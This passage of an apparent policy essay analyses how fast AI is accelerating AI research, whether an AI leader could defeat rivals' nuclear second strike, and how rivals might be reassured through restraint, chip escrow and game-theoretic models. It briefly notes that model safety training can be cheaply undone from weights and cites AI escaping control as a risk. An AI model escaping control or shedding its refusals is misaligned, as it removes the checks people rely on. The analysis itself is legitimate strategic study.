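Slow outgrowth has limits that a sudden leap does not. A booming economy needs minerals, energy and customers, and some of these are in countries that could refuse to trade. Rivals would also have years to form alliances or secure their nuclear forces. The country with the best models might not grow fastest, either. China, with its much larger electricity supply, might do better once growth depended on building factories and robots. A slow takeoff therefore gives rivals a much better chance than a fast one, but it can still end in unipolarity if they treat each year's change as too small to matter.

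### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on the current pace of AI progress comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's benchmark index, on which Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since.

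Progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

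Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms normally supply half of it, and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

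Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses,

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays on trend, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she thinks researchers may now need to be sped up about tenfold. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold speedup in informal polls, although METR treats these as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers'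 output.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly what counting 80 percent of METR's acceleration gives. Their most aggressive forecast from August gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

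### Reasons to expect a slower takeoff

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind about what they imply. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli thinks growth in experiment compute probably explains about as much of the acceleration as AI does, because a company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more chips for experiments. In Cotra's formula, doubling experiment compute halves the labour needed to explain a given speedup.

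He also doubts that researchers have become many times faster. By his calculation, if AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer firing 98 percent of them to giving up its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar choice. The median answer was to give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute, to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli converts this to a speedup of only about 1.3 times for each researcher, and 10 to 12 percent for overall progress. He expects the true effect to be slightly larger.

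If experiments are the bottleneck, rivals benefit because the takeoff lasts longer and attacks on chips and data centres do more to slow it. But the United States has far more chips than China, so it would still have an advantage in a slower takeoff that depended on compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between these two. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. METR's findings convinced him that the first step is much stronger than he had thought, but changed his view of the other two only slightly. The findings count against the idea that extra labour barely helps without more compute, but they don't test the more moderate idea that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. He says that whether progress would keep accelerating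 after full automation "could still go either way".

Other sceptics doubt the feedback loop itself. Naam (2026) calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, though he wrote this in September, before METR's report. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that even if AI can do every well-defined task, people will still have to do the parts of research that are hard to specify. He expects no sudden change as the share of automated tasks approaches 100 percent.

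Progress can also speed up without a self-sustaining loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Two separate straight lines fitted these three measures best, which suggests that progress sped up once rather than continuing to accelerate.

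Even if a company automated AI research, its AI might need years to become superhuman at everything else. Tadepalli notes that many sceptics expect the bottleneck here, for example because data in other fields is hard to collect, and METR did not study it. A decisive advantage would require progress in weapons and intelligence as well as in AI research, so the delay could give rivals a good deal of extra time.

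### Which case the estimates describe

The first clock may already be running. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, and Cotra thinks it already has. The public part of this warning had reached China by 12 November, a week after METR's report, when 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune") reported METR's figures and the AI Futures Project's new forecast.

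A rival that relied on released models might have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Rivals also had no obvious moment to object. One version of the AI Futures Project's calculations assumes that the speedup from AI grew from 1.2 times in May to 1.7 times in November, and neither figure is a natural red line.

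Counting from November 2026, the new forecast is close to the one-year case. If AI surpasses top experts before 2028, rivals have at most about fourteen months, plus however long the leader needs to turn that ability into military power. A response that takes six months could still arrive in time if rivals started now, but if they waited until AI research was fully automated, they might have only a few months left. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives about a year from now, but only if software can drive an intelligence explosion without more hardware. Cotra's naive extrapolation gives a similar date.

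Others expect somewhat longer timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which is closer to the five-year case. The sceptical arguments of Tadepalli, Naam and Narayanan also point to five years or more, though none rules out rapid progress.

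None of these forecasts has the whole process taking only a month. In August the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff, because many software improvements help only after developers train a new model. A sudden final stage is still possible, and it would be enough to defeat a rival that had ignored the earlier stages.

The takeoff seems most likely to last between one and five years, but forecasts change too much for a government to plan around. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's *AI 2027* scenario. At that rate, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would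 last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November, the group thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the same scenario. A Chinese official who followed these forecasts could have decided in the winter that there was time to build chips, only to find by autumn that there was barely enough left to plan an attack.

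## Nuclear retaliation as a limit on an AI leader

Rivals that act too late to stop an AI leader may still have nuclear weapons. If enough of those weapons would survive an attack, the leader could not invade a rival or overthrow its government without putting its own cities at risk. The leader would have to remove a nuclear power's second-strike capability to gain a decisive strategic advantage over it.

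Nuclear powers protect their ability to retaliate in different ways. The United States has missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China move some of their missiles on trucks. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about AI's effect on these forces in Foreign Affairs in 2025 and later explained their argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They describe three ways an AI leader could defeat a rival's second strike. The leader could destroy every weapon before the rival launches it, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also disable the command systems that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. A leader that could do none of these perfectly might combine them.

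### How many warheads get through

If *N* warheads survive a first strike and a missile defence stops each one with probability *d*, the average number that get through is

*N* × (1 − *d*).

Against 300 surviving warheads, a defence that stops 99 percent lets about three through, and each could destroy a city. If the defence has a probability *d* of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* warheads gets through is 1 − *d*ᴺ, or about 95 percent here. The table gives the average number that get through, with the chance of at least one in brackets.

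| Surviving warheads | 90% stopped | 99% stopped | 99.9% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 (65%) | 0.1 (10%) | 0.01 (1%) |
| 50 | 5 (99%) | 0.5 (39%) | 0.05 (5%) |
| 300 | 30 (near certain) | 3 (95%) | 0.3 (26%) |
| 1,000 | 100 (near certain) | 10 (near certain) | 1 (63%) |

To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 300 warheads, the defence would need a better than 99.96 percent chance of stopping each one.

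A first strike leaves the defence fewer warheads to stop. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimates that China has about 620 warheads (Choi, 2026, *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). Suppose all of them were ready to launch and an attack destroyed 95 percent. A defence with a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead would then face 31, and the chance that at least one got through would be 27 percent. If China had 1,000 warheads, the same attack would leave 50, and the chance would rise to 39 percent.

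Real failures would probably not be independent. A defence might stop every warhead unless it has one undiscovered flaw, in which case it would stop none. If the chance of such a flaw is 1 percent, this defence also stops 99 percent of warheads on average, but it lets through either none of the 300 or all of them. The leader could not easily tell from peacetime tests which kind of defence it had.

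Strategists disagree about how much damage is enough to deter. Most academics think that destroying nine-tenths of Russia's or China's weapons would hardly matter, because the remaining tenth would still be devastating. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty and that a state able to limit its losses can make more credible threats. If this view is right, AI could weaken deterrence long before it made a perfect attack possible.

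Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming paper, considers an AI-enabled decisive advantage unlikely on technical grounds. The leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level, and many demanding conditions would have to hold at once. Delaney suggests in an essay for IAPS that dozens of warheads might survive even an attack planned by a superintelligence. If so, the arithmetic above implies that the leader would need an almost perfect missile defence.

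### Finding every submarine and launcher

Submarines are the hardest targets. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. They are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that scan for surface wakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan, an American lieutenant general, warns that a system that could reliably find submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

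The submarines' owners could jam the sensors or play recorded submarine sounds underwater to create false targets. Russia and China could also keep their submarines close to home, where they are easier to guard. Fearon, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, passes on a suggestion to put the submarines in large lakes such as Lake Baikal, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed even one submarine might face devastating retaliation.

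Retaliatory nuclear forces have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise. The submarines were easier to track because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even so, the United States never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

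Mobile launchers look more exposed to AI. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and software trained to recognise launchers could greatly reduce the area US forces would have to search and bomb. The defender could respond without advanced AI by covering roads with netting, building decoys or driving the launchers faster.

The attacker has to succeed against all these targets at nearly the same moment. If a strike had to destroy 100 targets and had a 99 percent chance with each, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. Fearon adds that a real attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse realistically, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the odds. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining the sensor data might be computationally intractable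 for any machine. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he was not sure he would go that far.

### Stopping the order to retaliate

AI might be most likely to help an attacker through a cyberattack on command systems, which could delay retaliation while the attacker hunted for surviving weapons. But the attacker would need lasting access to some of the best-protected networks in the world, and could not test its software on them without risking discovery. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Fearon suggests isolating command systems more strictly from outside networks and using random codes printed on paper.

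Drones are another possibility. *Against racing to AGI* warns that autonomous weapons could strike command posts and nuclear forces unusually fast. Delaney considers miniature drones that would block missile launchers with small explosions, but doubts they would disable the whole arsenal.

Even a successful attack on a government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

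### The case that AI could do it anyway

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might overcome these obstacles. They call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", so the leader would not have to rely on a single invention, such as a sensor that could find submarines anywhere in the oceans. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects an advantage that would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

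*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed argument. It argues that cost, more than physical limits, has kept states from being able to disarm a nuclear power. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader could buy ten interceptors for the price of each missile. Even if each interceptor had only a 50 percent chance of hitting, firing ten at each warhead would stop 99.9 percent of them.

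Decoys could undo much of this. If each missile carried one warhead and nine decoys that looked the same to the leader's sensors, the leader would have only one interceptor per object and would stop half the warheads. Most space-based interceptors are also over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, says the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile.

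Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. His evidence includes the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration take up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made both free but production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper production, which Pimpale thinks is possible because engineers do much of the work on a factory's output and because parts often cost far more than their materials. For example, a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

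He would spend the savings on large fleets of satellites that use radar and lasers to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He also expects very small warheads to be enough once missiles are more accurate. A first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make leaders less reluctant to order one.

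The speed of weapons research could matter as much as its cost. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI compressed decades of weapons research into those years, the submarine might be vulnerable before it entered service, and the United States would need another decade to replace it.

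Physical construction would also slow the leader. The Trump administration has estimated, perhaps optimistically, that its Golden Dome missile defence would take three years to build. A rival could see the satellites and interceptors being deployed and respond before they were ready. Winter-Levy is more worried about AI that locates a rival's weapons using data the leader already collects, because nobody outside would see the new capability. This would threaten mobile launchers more than submarines, since existing satellites observe land much better than the deep ocean.

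The sceptics are more convincing about the first few years after a breakthrough, when the leader would have better designs but few new weapons. A longer lead would help Pimpale's case, especially if automated factories made weapons quickly and the rival had nothing similar. Even then, a president would have to start a nuclear war based on an AI system's confident assessment that it had found all of the rival's nuclear weapons. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and chose not to attack it.

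### More warheads and less time to decide

*China’s Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's nuclear arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the current total at about 600, slightly below SIPRI's figure. By January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three large silo fields and was completing 30 more silos in mountainous areas, according to Defence Industry Europe.

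AI probably did not cause this build-up. Zhang interprets Chinese sources as showing that the size of the force has followed leaders' judgements about who their main adversary is. But whatever their original purpose, the extra warheads would make an American first strike harder. All else equal, doubling the number that survive such a strike doubles the number that get through a defence.

Russia has also prepared for better missile defence. Fearon reports that American work on such defences and the US withdrawal from the treaty limiting them seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that could attack a coastal city. He expects other states to consider smuggling nuclear weapons into an adversary's territory if missiles can no longer get through. Hidden bombs would be a very dangerous deterrent, since they could be stolen, and their discovery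 in a crisis could look like the start of an attack.

Missile defences can leave everyone worse off if they frighten rivals into building more weapons. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's. Russia and China would still have reason to add weapons in case the system improved. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, so the limits on such a race are weak. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear powers had 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier.

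A state that could not build weapons quickly might change how it launches the ones it has. It could fire as soon as its sensors reported an attack, give local commanders authority to retaliate, or let a computer decide. Each option makes it harder for an attacker to stop retaliation by killing the country's leaders, but also makes an accidental war more likely. If such a change added a 0.5 percent chance of accidental launch each year, the added chance of at least one accidental launch over twenty years would be almost 10 percent.

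Horowitz (2026) argues that states confident in their second strike are less likely to use AI in ways that could escalate a crisis at machine speed. Rendall and colleagues similarly think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. An AI leader could therefore make its own cities less safe by frightening a rival, even if it never intended to attack. Governments often promise to keep a person involved in launch decisions, but according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how to do this in practice.

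### Surviving without staying equal

North Korea shows how well nuclear weapons can protect a weak state. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times larger than North Korea's, yet the two countries have been unable to make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival may be willing to accept more of that risk than a much richer opponent.

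If nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world", as a commentary from LawAI puts it. But a state can have nuclear weapons and still have little influence. North Korea's weapons protect its regime, but they don't give it markets, allies or a say in how other countries use AI. It remains poor, isolated and unable to shape most of what happens outside its borders. A nuclear state left far behind by an AI leader might end up in a similar position.

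Nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are very high. China could plausibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but a threat over losing export markets to American companies would be hard to believe. An AI leader could therefore gain much wealth and influence without giving its rivals a reason to use their nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that the leader might also make a series of demands, each too small to fight over. This would still be risky, because nobody knows in advance which demand a rival would refuse even if it meant nuclear war. If each of twenty demands carried a 2 percent risk of nuclear war, the combined risk would be about 33 percent.

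The same post argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, so they help most if it can use that time to improve its AI and its forces. China probably could, because it has its own AI industry. Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, and its economic influence could shrink until nuclear threats were nearly its only leverage. The Soviet Union collapsed from economic and political failure at home despite having thousands of nuclear weapons. The smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm, and most of them depend more on trade with stronger countries.

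Most states have no nuclear weapons. Japan and Germany rely on the United States for nuclear protection, which would be little help if the United States were the AI leader they feared.

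## How a leader can weaken the response

An AI leader can start weakening its rivals' response long before they act. It can make its data centres harder to destroy, hide its progress, threaten retaliation, share the benefits with countries that might join a coalition, or persuade rivals that it would not use its power against them. Some of these measures conflict. Secrecy makes it harder for a rival to find the right target, but it also stops the leader from proving that it is not building anything dangerous.

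### Hardening and dispersal

Better computer security is the cheapest protection against sabotage, and AI companies need it anyway to prevent theft. They can start improving it immediately, and it makes covert attacks less likely to succeed. It doesn't protect against missiles, which a rival might use if it lost its other options.

Spreading AI chips across more sites helps protect them against missiles. Suppose that a rival can destroy ten sites. A leader with all its chips at ten sites could lose everything. If it spread them evenly over fifty, it would lose a fifth, which would set it back about three months if its compute was growing 2.5-fold a year. It would not have to move its existing chips, because at that rate three-fifths of the compute it will own in a year will be in chips it has yet to install, and it could put those at new sites. It would have to pay for more land, guards and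 power connections, and chips at different sites would communicate more slowly during a training run.

Underground data centres would be safer still, though Hendrycks and colleagues think frontier ones are too big and hot to bury easily. The delay would probably set the leader back more than the expense. Suppose, for illustration, that going underground raised the price of a data centre and its chips by a quarter. The same budget would buy a fifth fewer chips, a loss of about three months' growth. If all the leader's new chips also had to wait an extra year for the tunnels, it would end that year with only 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had, as if an attack had destroyed the other three-fifths. A sensible leader would therefore bury only what it most needed to protect, such as copies of its model weights and enough chips to continue its most important research.

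Once a leader has hardened its facilities, an attack is less likely because it would achieve less, but the prospect of hardening can prompt a rival to attack sooner. A rival that thinks an attack has a 60 percent chance of working this year and a 20 percent chance after the leader finishes its bunkers has a reason to attack now. Hardening is therefore safest while the leader's lead is still small and nobody is seriously considering an attack.

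### Secrecy

A company can hide a new model immediately by not releasing it, but then it earns nothing from customers for that model, and it may have to keep many of its own researchers away from the work. Hiding a large data centre is much harder, so a leader can conceal its AI's capabilities more easily than its computing power.

Effective secrecy keeps a rival from learning that it has a reason to attack, but partial secrecy may make an attack more likely, because the rival can no longer reassure itself by looking. Suppose China thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the United States has a secret superintelligence project, and that Chinese spies would detect such a project 80 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 5 percent. If tighter secrecy cuts the detection rate to 20 percent, finding nothing lowers the chance to only about 17 percent, so the United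 States would look more dangerous even if it had no such project.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the opposite of both secrecy and hardening. In its scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up and deliberately accepts "mutually assured compute destruction". The purpose of the plan is for the leader to give up its lead.

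### Threats of retaliation

A government can threaten retaliation within a day and loses little by doing so unless a rival tests the threat. The threat makes an attack less attractive, but it deters much less if the attacker might stay hidden. If the United States would identify a saboteur half the time and retaliate in half of those cases, a penalty of 100 deters only as much as a guaranteed penalty of 25. A missile strike leaves little doubt about who launched it, so threats probably deter open attacks better than covert ones.

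A leader's threats to retaliate for sabotage are least likely to deter a rival that thinks its survival is at stake. Patell and Guest warn that such a rival might accept the risk of nuclear war to protect its sovereignty. The leader may also struggle to make its threats convincing. In an essay for IAPS, Delaney considers the possibility that the United States would abandon superintelligence rather than risk a world war. A government that cautious would also hesitate to start a war over a damaged data centre. Threats of smaller penalties are easier to believe, and Mazarr wants the United States to be able to retaliate with a wide range of tools so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

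### Sharing the benefits

Sharing works best with countries that already have reasons to bandwagon. The leader can give them access to its models within days, but building data centres on their territory takes much longer. Each country that accepts is one fewer that could join an opposing coalition. Chips and model weights strengthen the recipient and may reach a rival, while new medicines or cheap AI services give away much less of the leader's advantage.

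Sharing wealth should become easier for the leader as its economy grows. If AI made its economy ten times larger, a tenth of its output would equal its whole economy today. It could pay other countries very well to stay out of a coalition and still keep most of the gains. China would find such an offer harder to accept, because it might have no way to make the United States keep paying. Sharing therefore works better for breaking up coalitions than for preventing an attack by the main rival.

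### Demonstrating restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to. They think this reassurance would serve the country's own interests, since a preventive war would do it great harm even if it won. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

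Promises alone are easy to make, so Patell and Guest look for costly signals, which are actions whose cost reveals something about a state's intentions or gives it a reason to keep its word. China would learn nothing about America's intentions if America simply spent money. A peaceful America would pay to avoid a Chinese attack, but an America bent on conquest would pay even more, because it has more to gain from reaching a decisive advantage undisturbed.

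A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful. In their model, China can safely hold back if

*m* ≥ *V*,

where *m* is the penalty and *V* is what an aggressive America would gain by using its advantage. The penalty does not reveal whether America is peaceful. It works because even an aggressive America would do better by keeping its promise. The usual penalties are a damaged reputation abroad and angry voters at home, and both look small beside lasting dominance. Voters might not even object if a president broke a promise to a foreign rival and the United States benefited.

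Advanced AI makes such commitments harder in two ways. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that AI could make a country so powerful that others could no longer punish it effectively. A fine that would hurt the United States today might be trivial once AI had made it far richer. The second is the type shift problem, which is that a peaceful government may become aggressive or lose office to one that is. If China thinks domination would be four times as bad as a preventive war, then by Patell and Guest's formula it should attack if it sees more than a 25 percent chance of such a change. If each US presidential election carries a 10 percent chance, a US promise would be enough to prevent an attack through two elections, when the combined chance is 19 percent, but not three, when it reaches 27 percent.

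A more ambitious approach is to remove the option of conquest altogether, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. American developers might build AI that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuses to do so whoever asks. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can undo much of its training for little money. An AI system that was good at science in general might still produce discoveries that led to such weapons, or help to build a successor without the same limits. Another possibility is to build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, but someone would have to ensure that neither side could trick them. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory is a simpler case, because it only has to detect its own location.

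For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest measures that are individually weak:

- sustained diplomacy
- respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that tell AI models how to behave
- officials with a record of restraint
- a stronger role for Congress in decisions to use force

The last of these would need careful drafting. A bill introduced in 2014 would have applied to combat operations by American forces that lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

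Weak measures can still be worthwhile because China does not have to be certain of American restraint. Suppose again that China gives even odds to each of the three beliefs that Patell and Guest list, which makes the chance of being overpowered 12.5 percent. If American restraint lowers China's estimate of the chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage from 50 to 30 percent, the chance of being overpowered falls to 7.5 percent. That would be enough to prevent a war that would be a tenth as bad for China as being overpowered.

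### A test case: chips held abroad

Patell and Guest's most concrete proposal is an escrow of AI chips. The United States would put many of its chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment by attacking a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could keep using them as long as it honored the commitment, so the arrangement could last indefinitely.

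If the United States put half of its compute in escrow and lost it, its hardware would be about nine months behind schedule at 2.5-fold annual growth. That would be a painful penalty for breaking a minor agreement, but it is tiny compared with the value of permanent dominance, so it fails the test *m* ≥ *V* in the situation China would fear most. Even losing 90 percent would set the hardware back by only two and a half years. The loss would matter more if the United States needed those chips to run the attack, but weapons AI had already designed would still work.

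A suitable host would also be hard to find, because it would have to be independent enough to defy Washington and able to destroy the chips before American forces took them back. Patell and Guest point out that, with such a host, the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone. The United Arab Emirates already hosts many American chips, but it depends too much on American goodwill to be a convincing choice. China would also need to know how much compute the United States kept at home, since an escrow of half the declared American chips would mean little if there were undeclared ones.

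Escrow would be slow to set up, because the host would need data centres and power. It would also expose American chips and models to theft. It fails as a guarantee against conquest, but it might help earlier, when the United States has a modest lead and a nine-month setback could let China catch up.

### Resilience instead of sabotage

Under MAIM, the leader stays open to attack so that its rivals can stop a bid for dominance. Mazarr proposes an alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would publicly reassure China, avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others, and work with China on shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. It would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind.

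Mazarr's plan centres on resilience. The United States would disperse, hide, harden and defend its AI infrastructure, and prepare its power grids and other essential services to keep working through an attack. Mazarr wants both countries to be confident that neither could suddenly subdue the other. The promises he proposes would be quick and easy to make, but the protection behind them would take years to build.

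The plan depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, as he expects. If it does, a country that keeps up in AI has little to fear from leaving its rival's projects alone. But if one country pulled far ahead in a few months, the other would have promised not to use one of its few remaining ways to stop it. The plan also has some internal tension, because each country would try to learn as much as possible about projects the other was trying to hide.

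Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy has a more limited aim. It would prepare the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever route development takes and whoever gets there first, by making the AI industry more resilient and developing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. It would not try to win the race or slow it down. Unlike MAIM, which tries to deter dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them, Rideout tries to deter attacks by making them fail. This would reassure a country that fears sabotage, but it would also reduce a weaker rival's power to restrain the leader.

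### When mutual restraint is stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when two countries could both choose to develop AGI carefully instead of rushing. Exactly one country develops AGI first, and rushing improves a country's chances of being first. But if either country rushes, both suffer an expected harm *c* from accidents, misuse or war.

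Suppose, for example, that finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 2, and that a careful country has a 25 percent chance of beating one that rushes. The table lists the United States' payoff first and China's second.

| United States | China | Harm from rushing is 1 | Harm from rushing is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Careful | Rushes | 3, 7 | 1, 5 |
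| Rushes | Careful | 7, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

When the harm is 1, each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both end up with 5, although they would have had 6 each if both had been careful, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is 3, neither gains by rushing if the other is careful, so restraint is stable once both have chosen it. Rushing is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to rush does better by rushing too.

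The general condition for stable restraint is

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) < *c*,

where *x* is a careful country's chance of beating one that rushes, *A* is the value of finishing first and *B* is the value of finishing second. The left side is what a country gains by rushing alone, before counting the harm. It equals 2 in the example.

A leader can affect this condition by making second place less frightening. If both countries credibly agreed to share the benefits, raising the value of second place (*B*) from 2 to 7, the gain from rushing would fall from 2 to 0.75. Restraint would then be stable even if the harm was only 1. A government that expects the loser to be at the winner's mercy will assign a very low value to *B*, which makes rushing more attractive.

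In another version of the model, restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Suppose each round is a year and the harm is 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, restraint is stable when careful development earns at least 0.11 more per year than rushing alone would. At a 50 percent chance, it has to earn at least 1 more. Restraint may already be hard, since companies often earn more by releasing better models sooner.

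Philip Root's 2026 study for RAND is more pessimistic. The two countries in his model sabotage each other even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth, and repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes both make the outcome worse. In the model that Abraham and colleagues use, repeated play can help, because if one country rushes, the other can punish it by rushing permanently from then on. In both studies, the conditions for cooperation are best when the countries share a serious danger. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model once he adds the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that escapes control.

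Neither study shows what the United States and China would do. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries are equally strong and agree on the risks, but in late 2026 the United States is ahead and the two governments may disagree about the risks. Companies can also make commitments. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses those made in September by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others. A rival would have to judge whether the companies would keep such commitments once one of them thought it could win, and whether the US government would let them do so.

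### What verification would have to show

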